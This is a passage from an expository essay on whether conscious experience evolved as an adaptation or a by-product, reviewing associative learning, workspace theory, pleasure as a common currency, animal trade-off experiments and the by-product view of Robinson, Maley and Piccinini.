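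The evidence for the animals on the list is also incomplete. Experimenters have found second-order conditioning, trace conditioning and learning about novel compounds in rats, rabbits, pigeons and goldfish, but in separate experiments. Real honeybees can learn about new combinations of visual features and show second-order conditioning with smells. As far as Birch and colleagues knew in 2020, nobody had tested whether any animal could do everything the imaginary bee does.

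This matters because people seem able to do some of the parts unconsciously. In *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness*, his 2019 review of Ginsburg and Jablonka's book, the philosopher Jonathan Birch criticised them for treating abilities such as navigation and numerical learning as stand-ins for UAL. He thought it premature to conclude that honeybees, or any other invertebrates, probably have the full capacity.

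Ginsburg and Jablonka place the origin of UAL in the Cambrian period, about 540 to 485 million years ago, for two reasons. If nearly all living vertebrates have it, they probably inherited it from a common ancestor, and vertebrates first appeared in the Cambrian. Fossilised brains of early arthropods and vertebrates also appear to have the structures that support UAL in their living relatives. The ancestors of octopuses and squid seem to have acquired the ability some 250 million years later, under pressure from fish that hunted them. On this account, experience evolved two or three times.

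Ginsburg and Jablonka also suggest that learning helped to cause the Cambrian explosion, when most of the major animal groups appeared. In their account, predators that could learn were more dangerous, so their prey had to evolve better defences, and the predators then had to improve in turn. Birch and colleagues concede that nobody can test this claim experimentally, but they think some related ideas are testable. One is that unlimited associative learning (UAL) led to the evolution of active forgetting, because animals that learn so readily also learn to react to many false alarms.

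This history of learning is evidence of when experience began only if the marker is reliable. Even then, it gives only the latest date at which experience could have begun, since simpler animals may have had it earlier.

### Mental selection

In their 2025 paper, Jablonka and Ginsburg argue that experience has changed the course of evolution. They call selection that depends on what conscious animals perceive and want "mental selection". They place it between ordinary natural selection, which needs no minds, and the artificial selection people carry out when they breed plants and animals.

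One of their examples is the giant prickly stick insect. Its young hatch in ants' nests and look like ants, while the adults look like the crumpled leaves they sit on. The disguise became this detailed only because predators such as birds and reptiles noticed the slightly less convincing insects and ate them. Mate choice works similarly. A male peacock spider raises a brightly patterned flap, waves his legs and vibrates in front of a female, who may eat him if he performs poorly.

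If Jablonka and Ginsburg are right, experience has shaped the bodies of many organisms that have none themselves, because only the animal that does the choosing has to be conscious. Bee orchids have no experience, but they look and smell like female bees because male bees chose the most convincing flowers and pollinated them. Flowers that rely on the wind alone have no colour or scent.

The examples show that perception and choice have had enormous effects on evolution, but they give much less support to the claim that these effects required experience. A bee that told orchids apart without experiencing anything would visit the same flowers and drive the same evolution. Jablonka and Ginsburg acknowledge that their conclusion rests on their theory that the cognition behind UAL brings experience with it. Mental selection therefore follows from the theory and is not independent evidence that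 experience guides the choices.

### Broadcasting information across the brain

Global workspace theory gives a more general account of flexibility. The psychologist Bernard Baars developed it, and Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux turned it into a theory about neurons. According to the theory, the brain contains many specialised processes that run simultaneously and mostly unconsciously. Their results compete for attention, and the winning result becomes available to all the other processes, including those for memory, evaluation, speech and movement. Baars compares this to a "central information exchange".

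Broadcasting could help with new problems because it doesn't require evolution or anything else to fix in advance which processes will need which information. The driver who sees that the road is closed can combine this with a memory of another route, an estimate of the time and a promise to be home by six. Broadcasting could also help with tasks that take several steps, since the result of one step becomes available to whichever process carries out the next.

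Tecumseh Fitch has proposed a further benefit, summarised in his joint introduction with Allen and Roskies. Many brain circuits may contribute to a decision that turns out well or badly. Fitch suggests that conscious events happen one after another because the brain broadcasts each decision and its outcome to all of these circuits, so that it can assign credit or blame and do better next time.

UAL is closely related to workspace theory. Zacks and Jablonka (2023) explain in *The evolutionary origins of the Global Neuronal Workspace in vertebrates* that Ginsburg and Jablonka drew on workspace theory for their list of hallmarks. Anyone who doubts that broadcasting involves experience therefore has a reason to doubt UAL too.

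Broadcasting provides access, in Block's sense, but Mikhalevich sees no clear reason to think that the information is also felt. Even if it always is, the feeling might only accompany the broadcasting. Baars and two colleagues have written that sensory consciousness is "profoundly embedded" in adaptive brain functions, and Mikhalevich answers that a thing can be embedded in useful functions without contributing to them. She concludes that workspace theory is compatible with experience being either an adaptation or a by-product, and that UAL inherits this problem.

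Birch and colleagues predict that people cannot perform unlimited associative learning (UAL) with stimuli they do not consciously perceive. Studies have so far tested only parts of this prediction, with mixed results. *Awareness is required for autonomic performance monitoring in instrumental learning* reports that people failed to learn which cues predicted rewards when they were unaware of the cues. But *Fishnition* cites successful trace conditioning with masked stimuli and in patients in a vegetative state.

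If people could perform UAL without awareness of the stimuli, experience would not be necessary for it, though Birch notes that experience might still make the learning faster or more reliable. If people could perform UAL only when aware of the stimuli, as predicted, the brain's broadcasting of those stimuli could still explain the learning on its own, because the stimuli people experience may be the same ones their brains broadcast.

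The best reply is Jablonka and Ginsburg's view that the processes behind the eight hallmarks, working together, constitute experience in its simplest form, just as interacting chemical reactions constitute life. Nobody asks what being alive adds to a bacterium that already feeds, maintains itself and reproduces. If experience is like life in this way, then whenever the processing helps a bee find nectar, the experience does too. Jablonka and Ginsburg admit "some gap" between experience itself and any description of behaviour and brains, but think their description comes as close as biology can.

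Mikhalevich's argument against a similar move about valence also applies here. She asks us to imagine that a quirk of development made every bird's feathers blue. Blueness would then be a property of every wing, but it would have no role in flight, because birds would fly just as well with feathers of another colour. Similarly, experience could be a property of every brain capable of UAL without helping any animal to learn.

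Jablonka and Ginsburg could answer that this comparison treats experience as separable from the processes, which they deny. We can imagine changing the colour of a feather without changing the wing, but if experience is the whole set of processes, nobody could remove it and leave the processes running.

That answer is good if Jablonka and Ginsburg are right that the processes constitute experience, but their argument for the marker does not show this. In that argument, they claim only that, given the actual laws of nature, living organisms with the eight hallmarks have experience. Birch and colleagues stress that the possibility of zombies is irrelevant to this claim. An epiphenomenalist could accept it and add that the processes cause experience, which itself has no effects. To show that experience has effects, Jablonka and Ginsburg need physicalism or something like it, which facts about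 learning cannot establish.

### Lacalli's general and particular functions

The biologist Thurston Lacalli (2024), in *The function(s) of consciousness*, divides the possible functions of consciousness into general and particular ones, and describes two general functions. First, over many generations, evolution can build brain circuits that work through experience and allow behaviour that would not otherwise exist. Second, consciousness lets an individual change its built-in behaviour within moments, whereas natural selection would need many generations.

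Lacalli thinks both would be true whatever consciousness first evolved to do, so they don't explain why the brain doesn't do all its work "in the dark", a question Lacalli takes from the psychologist Max Velmans. An answer would have to identify the particular function that experience first performed and explain why experience was better than every unconscious alternative.

Lacalli proposes that subjective experience lets animals use memory to control motivation. For example, an early mammal moving towards food might notice a smell it once met in a dangerous place. The smell brings back a memory that causes a feeling of fear, and the fear slows the animal down or makes it turn away. After several such encounters, the animal's mental map of its territory includes how risky each place feels, so it can choose safer paths.

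In this example, the animal starts moving, perhaps for entirely unconscious reasons, and the fear arrives slightly later and changes what it does next. Lacalli's proposal is therefore compatible with a burnt hand leaving the stove before the pain begins, as long as there is slower behaviour for the feeling to influence.

Lacalli suggests that experience later became a means of overseeing the whole brain, much as in workspace theory, and that it might save on wiring. A conscious signal might reach many circuits without separate connections, as a radio broadcast reaches many listeners without cables. If so, experience would have an advantage over ordinary processing. But Lacalli acknowledges that nobody knows how neurons would receive such a signal, so there is no way to estimate the saving.

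Another suggestion, from Lacalli, is that experience gives meaning to what an animal senses. The genes that build the circuits for fear hold information about what harmed earlier generations, and each animal draws on this "species memory" when it feels afraid. But the genes behind an unfelt reflex also hold information about past dangers, so Lacalli still has to explain what the feeling adds to the inherited information.

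Lacalli is confident that Velmans' question has an answer, because experiences come in many distinct kinds. A chance mutation might have produced a first, rudimentary experience, but a range of different sensations could hardly have appeared unless selection had shaped them, which it could do only if they affected behaviour. This is a better argument than a general presumption that complex traits are useful. But one could still reply that selection shaped the neural circuits, which certainly affect behaviour, and that the sensations came to differ because the circuits did.

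Lacalli is more cautious about the particular function. Unconscious mechanisms might control motivation through memory just as well, and Lacalli calls it "something of a leap of faith" to suppose that conscious ones have an advantage. Two possible advantages are that experience helps the brain label memories so that it can find them again, and that a memory influences motivation more strongly when it becomes conscious. Lacalli hopes that research on how brains store and recall memories will settle the question. Such research could well show that conscious memories have more influence than unconscious ones, but researchers would then have to separate the effect of the feeling from the effect of whatever brain activity makes a memory conscious.

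## Proposals that experience serves valuation and motivation

Lacalli's early mammal only had to weigh some food against one bad memory. A real mammal may be hungry, cold and in sight of a predator, and it cannot feed, shelter and flee at the same time. Fitch and colleagues separate proposals about such choices from proposals about learning, because the animal has to decide what to do right now.

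An animal that always put escaping before getting warm, and getting warm before eating, would starve wherever predators were common. To do better, it needs some way to compare how hungry it is with how much danger it is in. Several researchers think pleasure and displeasure exist to make this comparison possible.

### Pleasure as a common currency

The physiologist Michel Cabanac proposed that animals convert all their needs into a single currency, felt pleasure and displeasure, and do whatever feels best on balance. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a small mammal can stay in its burrow, gather seeds near the entrance, or cross open ground to a bush full of berries. An owl is sitting near the bush. Positive numbers stand for pleasure and negative ones for displeasure.

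| Option | Food or hunger | Cold | Fear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the burrow | −6 | 0 | 0 | −6 |
| Gather seeds nearby | +3 | −4 | −1 | −2 |
| Cross to the berries | +8 | −6 | −5 | −3 |

The animal gathers seeds, since −2 is the best total. If the owl flies away and the fear drops to zero, the seeds total −1 and the berries +2, so the animal crosses to the bush. If the animal has just eaten, neither food may be worth enduring the cold. The animal doesn't need a separate rule for every combination of hunger, weather and predators.

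Cabanac looked for this kind of weighing in rats, as Brown and Birch (2025) recount in *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?* Rats that had to go through a cold tunnel to reach their food ate larger meals less often. In a later experiment, Balasko and Cabanac varied the temperature of the tunnel and the amount of saccharine in a drink at the far end. Thirsty rats drank a little more with each increase in warmth or sweetness, and the pattern was regular enough to predict how much a rat would drink at a new combination. If the rats had stopped caring about sweetness below a certain temperature, their drinking would not have changed so smoothly.

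Cabanac also pointed out that electrical stimulation of some brain areas rewards an animal without satisfying it. This suggests that the brain has a signal for reward in general, as well as signals for particular needs such as food. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024) reports that he and his colleagues also studied how people trade off cold and exertion, sweetness and sourness, and cold and money.

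The rat experiments are good evidence that animals can compare very different things on something like a common scale, but they do not show that the scale is made of feelings. The mammal in the table would make the same choices if the numbers stood for the strength of nerve signals it never felt. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* likewise concludes that Cabanac's proposal explains value-based choices but does not show that they all involve conscious pleasure.

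### Hermit crabs, bees and worms

Other experimenters have looked for trade-offs in animals much less like us, mainly to find out whether these animals feel pain. *Trade-Offs between Avoidance of Noxious Electric Shock and Avoidance of Bright Light*, a study of shore crabs, argues that a reflex should be the same whether an animal is hungry or full, even with food nearby. If the animal's other needs change how it responds to something harmful, its nervous system must be combining information about the harm and those needs in some way.

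Hermit crabs live in empty snail shells and prefer the shells of some species to others. *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes* describes two experiments in which Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel put crabs in preferred or less preferred shells and gave them electric shocks to the abdomen through the shells. In one, they slowly raised the voltage. The crabs first flinched at the same voltage in both kinds of shell, but they abandoned the less preferred shells at a lower voltage. In the other, each crab received ten equal shocks, 20 seconds apart, and more crabs left the less preferred shells than the preferred ones.

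*Potential Pain in Fish and Decapods* reports that the smell of a predator in the water also made crabs less likely to leave their shells. Brown and Birch add that shocked crabs tended the injured area, investigated the shell and were more willing to move to a new one for the next 24 hours. *Changing priorities about protective shelters* reports that a shore crab shocked in one dark shelter quickly learns to use another, so it has not just become averse to the dark.

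The hermit crab's flinch is like pulling back a burnt hand, which does not depend on pain. Leaving the shell is a slower behaviour, of the sort that a feeling could influence.

Gibbons and colleagues gave bumblebees a choice between feeders at room temperature and feeders on an unpleasantly hot surface. When both offered equally sweet sugar water, nearly all the bees avoided the heat. When the hot feeders were moderately sweeter, the bees split more evenly, and when they were much sweeter, most bees put up with the heat. The bees chose before they landed, so they must have relied on memory or learned associations. In a follow-up with only ten bees, they chose in the same pattern even though the feeders were empty during the test.

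The nematode worm *C. elegans* also makes trade-offs, although it has only 302 neurons. Experimenters place a harmful barrier of copper or fructose between a worm and an odour that usually signals food. The worm is more likely to cross if the odour is strong, if the barrier is weak, or if it has not eaten for a few hours.

The worm's behaviour looks much like the crabs', but researchers have worked out its circuits in detail, and in some cases the decision needs only three neurons. One sensory neuron responds to the odour and promotes moving forward, another responds to the barrier and promotes turning back, and a third combines their signals. Hunger makes the worm more likely to move forward by suppressing a feedback loop that normally strengthens the barrier signal. Brown and Birch see no sign that the worm represents the food itself, or tracks its own condition in any richer way than this.

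A hermit crab assesses its shell's size, weight, fit and colour, and can judge these by sight, touch or memory. Brown and Birch think that combining information in this way makes feeling more likely, though they do not rule out feeling in the worm. They list seven mechanisms that could produce a trade-off.

| Mechanism | How the crab would decide whether to leave its shell | Does feeling play a part? |
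|---|---|---|
| Conscious deliberation | It considers the pain together with what it knows about the shell | Yes |
| Automatic affective competition | It feels both the pain and the appeal of the shell, and the stronger feeling wins | Yes |
| Attention capture | Pain and appeal compete before either is conscious, and the crab feels only the winner | Yes |
| Affectively learned habits | Earlier pains and pleasures have trained it to leave or stay | Yes, during the training |
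| Unconscious capture | Unfelt signals for leaving and staying suppress each other | No |
| Unconsciously learned habits | An unfelt reward signal has trained it to leave or stay | No |
| Fixed decision rule | It follows an inherited rule that usually gives good results | No |

Some parasitic wasps, which lay their eggs in caterpillars or aphids, seem to use a fixed rule to decide when to leave one patch of hosts and look for another. In some species, the chance that a wasp leaves depends simply on how many hosts it has encountered in the patch.

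Cabanac's idea is closest to automatic affective competition, in which feelings give an animal's options values that it compares. Under attention capture, pain prevents this comparison. In a separate commentary, Brown argues that pain often does this, and doubts that even people have a common currency in experience. Someone who stubs a toe on the way to an appointment may find it hard to think about the appointment. A patient deciding whether to have an operation may well choose better after seeing a scan than while in agony.

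Experiments support part of this. Pain makes people worse at telling high tones from low ones and at remembering which letter they saw two letters ago. It also makes them take more risks and give more weight to immediate rewards. Brown and Birch suggest that pain might interfere with careful deliberation while driving an older and faster kind of decision, which may be the only kind some animals can make. An urgent interruption could be useful, but it is a different function from the one Cabanac proposed.

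To find out what feeling adds to a trade-off, researchers would need to compare trade-offs made with and without feeling. They have made many such comparisons for vision, but Brown and Birch are not sure that anyone has made them for trade-offs. Doing so would be difficult because scientists lack reliable ways to separate conscious from unconscious emotional states and disagree about whether unconscious ones exist.

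### Experiences worth having

Cabanac treats feelings as a means of choosing well. Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry (2022), in *Consciousness matters*, argue that experiences are also what people choose. Their "phenomenal worthiness" hypothesis is that experience has intrinsic value for whoever has it. An enjoyable taste, for example, is good in itself, whereas money is valuable only for what it can buy. They conclude that experience must have a function, because people do some things and avoid others for the experiences involved.

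Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry compare a hospital meal with an intravenous drip. Both restore the nutrients in the patient's blood, but the meal has extra value because the patient tastes it. They also imagine a slug without subjective experience, which evolution and learning have led to value foods according to their nutrients. If the slug became conscious, it could like or dislike a food regardless of how nourishing it was. They think this freedom explains why people do things like BASE jumping (parachuting from cliffs and buildings), where the thrill can outweigh a concern for safety.

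Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry also appeal to a thought experiment by the philosopher Charles Siewert. Suppose someone offers you a large reward to become a zombie that functions exactly as you do now but feels nothing. They expect most people to refuse, except perhaps to save a life or cure cancer. They think most would refuse even if the rest of their conscious life would be somewhat unpleasant. It seems absurd to them that something so important to us could serve no purpose.

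The thought experiment suggests that we value experience, but it cannot show that experience affects what we do, because it stipulates that losing experience would leave our functioning unchanged. The example of the meal does not show this either. The patient's preference for food over a drip clearly affects behaviour, but that preference could come from the brain's unfelt processing of taste.

Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry would say that without experience there is nobody for whom a reward means anything. They contrast people with learning programs such as AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself to play the board game Go. Rewards, they say, have no value for such programs. But these programs still learn to pursue their rewards, so if they feel nothing, a reward signal can direct behaviour without mattering to anyone.

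In *The value of consciousness* (2025), Moncoucy, Dołęga and colleagues give the hypothesis an evolutionary history. An animal cannot directly tell how much an action will contribute to its survival and reproduction, but it can tell how the action feels, and natural selection has made feelings a rough guide to that contribution. Thirst, for example, becomes more unpleasant the longer an animal goes without water, which alerts the animal to the problem and motivates it to find a drink.

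Moncoucy and colleagues apply this to the hot stove. A reflex pulls the hand away, but they think the person must feel pain to care about not touching the stove again. They cite people with pain asymbolia, who can say where an injury is but report that they no longer mind it. These people show no distress and do not protect themselves, even from lasting damage.

Pain asymbolia is more informative than being born unable to feel pain, because signals from the injury still reach the brain. It is good evidence that detecting harm is not enough to make people protect themselves, and that the brain must also register the harm as bad. But the condition usually results from brain damage or drugs that disrupt emotional processing, which could impair an unfelt evaluation of the injury as well as the felt unpleasantness. The cases therefore do not show which of the two normally protects people.

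Moncoucy and colleagues also argue that feelings can become goals in themselves. Sweetness was a useful sign of energy when food was scarce, but now that sugar is plentiful, people seek the taste even when it harms them. They compare this with Goodhart's law in economics, often stated as the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. On their view, experience began as an adaptation and then became a "runaway process" that can motivate behaviour with no benefit for survival or reproduction.

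They use this to answer the objection that experience is a by-product. They concede that unconscious signals could in principle have guided animals equally well, but say that people eat sweets for the pleasure, not to stimulate their opioid receptors. However, an unfelt reward signal could also stop tracking what is good for an animal, and the animal would then overeat in the same way. The way people describe their goals also does not settle what motivates them. Pleasure does affect behaviour if it is a brain process, but saying that it is one assumes physicalism. If pleasure is instead something the brain process produces, that process might cause both the pleasure and the pursuit of sweets.

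### Mattering to oneself

Humphrey also thinks that experience makes things matter, but he is less concerned with comparing options than with the individual who has them. He draws on a patient known as DB, who had blindsight after brain surgery. DB was astonished to learn how often his guesses were right, and felt that they had nothing to do with him. Humphrey concludes that if all our senses worked this way, we would have no sense of self.

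On Humphrey's account, once our ancestors' sensations acquired their rich felt quality, each individual began to matter to itself in a new way. It soon realised that others of its kind probably had selves too, and it could work out what they were feeling by imagining itself in their place. The advantages of rich sensation are therefore partly social, and Humphrey calls the result a "society of selves".

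Humphrey does not think that making choices requires any of this. He thinks many animals use something like a global workspace to compare options intelligently without feeling anything. He suspects that only mammals and birds have experience, and that it arose around 200 million years ago with warm blood. A rise in body temperature from about 15°C to between 37°C and 40°C would nearly triple the speed of nerve signals, which would make it easier for the brain to sustain the feedback loops that he thinks produce sensation.

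Humphrey's claim that lizards and fish feel nothing conflicts with Cabanac's proposal. Cabanac and his colleagues found that iguanas, goldfish and trout make trade-offs, as rats do. If Humphrey is right, the iguanas and fish do this without using feelings to compare their options.

Humphrey suggests looking for other signs of experience, such as seeking sensations for their own sake and understanding what others feel. He finds these signs in chimpanzees, dogs and parrots but not in octopuses. He guesses that an octopus would gain little from experience, because a stronger sense of self would hardly help it survive.

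His argument depends heavily on what is lost in blindsight. DB lacked visual sensations, but he also could not freely use what he saw in thought or speech. That loss of access might be enough to explain why his guesses did not seem to be his own. Losing ownership of one part of vision is also much less than losing the self altogether.

### Two other proposals

In *Phenomenal interface theory*, Klein and Barron (2025) consider a foraging bee, who has to choose between nectar and pollen, save energy, avoid predators and decide when to go home. They propose that a system in her brain, which they call a "phenomenal interface", combines what she perceives, the state of her body and what she has learned about value. It consists of the central complex, which tracks direction and corrects for the insect's own movement, and the mushroom bodies, which learn what is worth approaching or avoiding. Together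 they give the bee a view of the world from where she is, in which some things are attractive and others are not.

Klein and Barron, unlike Cabanac, doubt that a brain should reduce all values to a single number. In the burrow example, the berries would keep their separate scores of +8 for food, −6 for cold and −5 for fear, and a later process would choose between the options, perhaps by different rules in different circumstances. Keeping the scores separate would prevent a large amount of food from masking a deadly risk.

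Klein and Barron openly assume that this kind of processing is enough for experience. They compare themselves with the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan, who used genes' positions on chromosomes to explain why some are inherited together, before anyone knew how chromosomes carry heredity. This is a reasonable starting point, but it makes the interface what Niikawa and colleagues call a functional basis of experience, and it leaves open whether the resulting experience helps the bee choose.

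Kristin Andrews and Noam Miller think that experience was originally useful for social life. Their hypothesis, as summarised by Fitch and colleagues, concerns why selection favoured experience once it had appeared, and leaves open how it first appeared. On this account, as animal behaviour became more varied during the Cambrian period, animals living in groups had to pay closer attention to one another. Being apart from the group felt bad and being with it felt good, which helped them stay together and coordinate.

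Andrews and Miller offer three lines of evidence. Consciousness seems to be widespread among animals, which suggests an early origin. Brain systems for social thinking are closely tied to those for emotion. And many animals accept bodily pain to relieve social pain. *Potential Pain in Fish and Decapods* reports, for example, that fish trade off avoiding electric shocks against staying near a companion. These findings support the idea that social contact has great value for animals, but an attraction to the group could keep them together without being felt.

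### Whether valence must be felt

The same difficulty has come up with each of these proposals. In *Pondering “consciousness”*, a response to the journal issue that Fitch and colleagues edited, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (2025) says that researchers must explain why the things animals detect and react to are also felt. Mikhalevich develops a more specific objection to proposals based on valence, the positive or negative character of a state. It goes roughly as follows:

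1. Natural selection may have favoured valence because it helps animals choose and learn.
2. Valence may be able to do this without being felt.
3. If so, experience may be a by-product of selection for valence, unless the two are parts of a single trait.

Mikhalevich accepts the first step for the sake of argument. The second step depends on what valence is, and here she draws on the philosopher Peter Carruthers. On a hedonic view, valence is a felt quality that is good or bad in itself, so it requires experience. On Carruthers's own view, valence represents how good or bad something is for the organism, much as perception might represent how far away it is. Such a representation can be conscious but need not be. Others, including Birch, think valence is a kind of command, such as "more of this!" or "less of this!". Carruthers believes that this view, like the hedonic one, means valence must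 be conscious.

Research on simple animals does not settle the matter. Some snails and slugs have a circuit that marks what they sense as rewarding or harmful and directs them towards or away from it. The neurologist Todd Feinberg and the biologist Jon Mallatt suspect that this circuit has too few neurons to produce feelings. Supporters of the hedonic view must either attribute feelings to these animals or deny that the circuit involves valence. If approaching and withdrawing were reliable signs of valence, the hedonic view might even imply that bacteria have experience.

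The evidence from people is also disputed. A bad mood can affect someone's judgement without their noticing it, which seems to show that valence works unconsciously. But the person may feel irritable without recognising it, in which case the valence is still felt. Even if people could make choices with unfelt valence, other animals might still need the feeling. Mikhalevich mentions a suggestion by Mahr and Fischer that feeling good or bad lets an animal learn things about value that it otherwise couldn't. That would give experience a function, but so far it is speculation.

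### One trait or two

Suppose Carruthers is right that valence and experience can occur separately. Experience could still be an adaptation if both contribute to choosing or learning. It would also be an adaptation if it began as a by-product of valence but selection later maintained it because it helped with complex decisions. But if valence causes experience and only valence contributes to choosing or learning, experience is a by-product.

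Mikhalevich argues that even if valence is always felt, it does not follow that experience is an adaptation. The feeling might play no part in what valence does, just as the colour of her imaginary blue birds plays no part in flight. Supporters of the hedonic view can reply that valence consists of the feeling, so nothing would remain to guide the animal without it. They would then have to show that this feeling, rather than some unfelt process of evaluation, guides choices.

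Whether experience and valence form one trait also depends on how biologists divide an organism into traits, and they have no agreed method. One approach identifies traits by structure or appearance. The hurtfulness of pain and the feeling of pain always seem to occur together, so under this approach they would probably count as one trait. If that trait spread because it protected animals, experience would be part of an adaptation. But the same approach would make blueness part of the wing, so Mikhalevich sets it aside as too dependent on what people happen to notice.

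Another approach treats features as one trait if selection favoured them for the same effect. The parts of an eye form one trait because they all helped animals see. By this standard, experience and valence form one trait only if selection favoured both for the same effect, such as making better choices. Researchers therefore cannot infer that experience is an adaptation from the claim that the two are one trait, because establishing that claim would already require knowing that selection favoured experience.

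Pluralists think the right way to divide an organism into traits depends on the purpose of the research. Someone reconstructing ancestry might group features by common descent, while someone looking for general patterns in evolution might group bird and bat wings together even though they evolved separately. On this approach, felt valence could count as one trait in one study and two in another, and there may be no single correct answer to whether experience is an adaptation. But a pluralist can still ask whether an animal with unfelt valuations would choose differently, and the answer does not depend on how anyone counts traits.

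## The case that experience is an evolutionary by-product

If an animal with unfelt valuations would make the same choices as one with feelings, natural selection cannot have favoured feelings because they help animals choose. Robinson, Maley and Piccinini (2015), in *Is Consciousness a Spandrel?*, suggest that feelings may have no other benefit. On their "by-product or accident view", selection favoured complex brains for what they enable animals to do, and experience either comes with such brains or spread by chance. They don't claim to have shown this. They accept that experience may be an adaptation, but they think Humphrey and others are wrong to assume that it is.

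### Blind spots and blood types

The main example of such a by-product is the blind spot in the human eye. The fibres of the optic nerve run along the inner side of the retina and leave the eye through a hole, where the eye cannot detect light. The blind spot exists because the fibres need an exit, not because it is useful. The navel is also useless in itself, and is left over from the umbilical cord.

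An accident, by contrast, is not linked to any useful trait. Robinson and colleagues' examples are eye colour and blood type, which they say biologists believe have no adaptive value. Such traits can become more or less common through genetic drift, the effect of chance on which individuals reproduce. If a volcano happened to kill most of the striped members of a species, plain ones would become more common even if stripes made no difference to survival.

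If experience spread by drift, some people might not have it, just as some people don't have brown eyes. Robinson and colleagues point out that zombies "may be walking among us". These zombies could differ physically from conscious people, as long as they matched them in all the behaviour that matters for survival and reproduction. This is much less of a worry if experience is an unavoidable by-product of complex brains, because then everyone with such a brain has it.

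Explaining a trait as a by-product is still an evolutionary explanation. A biologist explains the blind spot by describing what selection favoured (an eye that can see) and how the anatomy of that eye produces a gap in vision. To explain experience as a by-product, a theorist would similarly identify a feature of brains, explain why selection favoured it, and show how experience comes with it. Robinson and colleagues stress this in response to the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who rejected standard evolutionary theory partly because it seemed unable to explain consciousness. They consider his rejection an overreaction, since the theory has never required every trait to have a function.

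The eye also shows the risk of giving up too soon on finding a function. Biologists long thought that the inward wiring of the retina was itself a slightly harmful accident. According to Robinson and colleagues, the more recent consensus is that this wiring lets enough light reach a special class of cells that help set the body clock and control the pupil. The blind spot is still a by-product, but the wiring that causes it now seems to have a function.

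### By-products can have effects

The by-product view differs from epiphenomenalism, the view that experience has no physical effects, because by-products usually do have physical effects. The human cortex is pinkish grey, for example, and its colour affects how it reflects light, although selection did not favour brains for their colour. Experience could likewise affect what people do, perhaps by leading them to write about sunsets, without ever having helped anyone survive or reproduce.

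The philosophers Thomas Polger and Owen Flanagan drew a similar distinction in *Consciousness, adaptation and epiphenomenalism* (2002). They introduced the term "etiological epiphenomenalism" for the view that consciousness is not an adaptation ("etiological" refers to a trait's causal history). Robinson and colleagues note that Polger and Flanagan later used the term more narrowly, for the view that consciousness has physical effects but that these are not adaptations. This narrower view contradicts ordinary epiphenomenalism.

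| View | Does experience have physical effects? | Did selection favour it for those effects? |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptationism about experience | Yes | Yes |
| By-product or accident view | Perhaps | No |
| Etiological epiphenomenalism, broad sense | Perhaps | No |
| Etiological epiphenomenalism, narrow sense | Yes | No |
| Epiphenomenalism | No | No |

Epiphenomenalists have to accept that experience is a by-product or an accident, because selection cannot favour a trait that has no effects. Robinson and colleagues argue that property dualists and some others must accept this too. But someone can think experience is a by-product without being an epiphenomenalist or a dualist.

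Polger and Flanagan applied their distinction to dreams. In *Dreaming is not an adaptation* (2000), Flanagan concludes that sleep is almost certainly an adaptation but dreaming isn't. According to a review of his book *Dreaming Souls* in American Scientist (2000), he regards dreams as by-products of sleep and consciousness but thinks people can still learn about themselves from them. Dreams may therefore be experiences that have effects, and even uses, without being adaptations.

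Neither philosopher concluded that experience in general is a by-product. Robinson and colleagues quote them as saying that nobody had given a credible account of consciousness as an adaptation. But they also quote them as saying that the apparent usefulness of consciousness makes adaptation the "null hypothesis", the one to assume until there is evidence against it.

### Three criteria for a by-product

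Robinson and colleagues propose three criteria for treating a trait as a candidate by-product. Without such criteria, biologists could apply the label to any trait whose function they had failed to find, and it would explain nothing.

The first condition is that the trait is not so harmful that selection would have removed it. They imagine a species whose horns are useful but bright white, which makes the animals easier for predators to see. If the animals could just as well grow darker horns, selection should eventually replace the white ones. If their horns can only be white, the colour will last as long as the horns are worth the extra danger.

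Experience passes this test, since it seems to have existed for a long time and there is no evidence that it does serious harm overall. Particular kinds of experience could still be harmful by-products. Robinson and colleagues cite Kenneth Sufka's argument that chronic pain results from combining ordinary pain with the nervous system's ability to change its connections, both of which are useful. But adaptations also pass this test, so passing it is no evidence that experience is a by-product.

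The second criterion is that the trait lacks an obvious benefit, a plausible route by which selection could have produced it, or both. Robinson and colleagues think experience lacks both, because every proposal about its benefits or its origin is controversial. They are right that these proposals are controversial, but that may only reflect how little anyone knows, since the wiring of the retina would once have met this criterion too.

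The third is that there is at least a hypothesis about what the trait is a by-product of. Robinson and colleagues suggest that a law of nature might connect experience to any system with enough tightly linked processing units, or to any sufficiently powerful information processor. The experience would then add nothing to the processing.

This is much less informative than the explanation of the blind spot, where anatomists can show exactly why there is a gap. A post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, *a new hypothesis about consciousness* (2018), raises the same problem for a similar proposal by Oakley and Halligan, in which the brain does its useful work independently of awareness: "If that's the case, why the leakage?" According to the post, probably no one knows enough about the brain to say whether its wiring makes awareness unavoidable.

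Experience is therefore a reasonable candidate for a by-product. But a trait whose function nobody has discovered could also meet all three criteria.

### Necessary for the job, or just how we do it

Robinson and colleagues also present adaptationists with a dilemma. When adaptationists claim that experience evolved because it helps with some mental function, such as planning, they could mean that nothing can perform that function without experience, or only that animals like us happen to need experience to perform it.

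Their objection to the stronger claim is that unconscious processes already do a great deal in people, and that machines perform many functions for which people need their minds, such as playing chess and solving problems. Machines have since become far more capable. By late 2026, AI systems had proved conjectures that mathematicians had worked on for decades, and they often finished programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

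The argument from capable machines generalises "conscious inessentialism", which Flanagan and Polger (1995) defend in *Zombies and the Function of Consciousness*. This is the view that any intelligent activity people carry out consciously could in principle be done without consciousness. Flanagan and Polger concluded that explaining why consciousness evolved is the hardest problem in the field, not that consciousness is useless.

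The argument works only if the machines lack experience. Robinson and colleagues say that machines do not appear to be conscious, and that we can at least explain everything they do in functional terms, without mentioning consciousness. But a complete account of a human brain might also explain everything the person does this way, and people do have experience. A functionalist may also reply that any machine that performed the right functions would be conscious. Capable machines are therefore a problem mainly for people who believe both that these machines feel nothing and that intelligent behaviour like theirs requires feeling.

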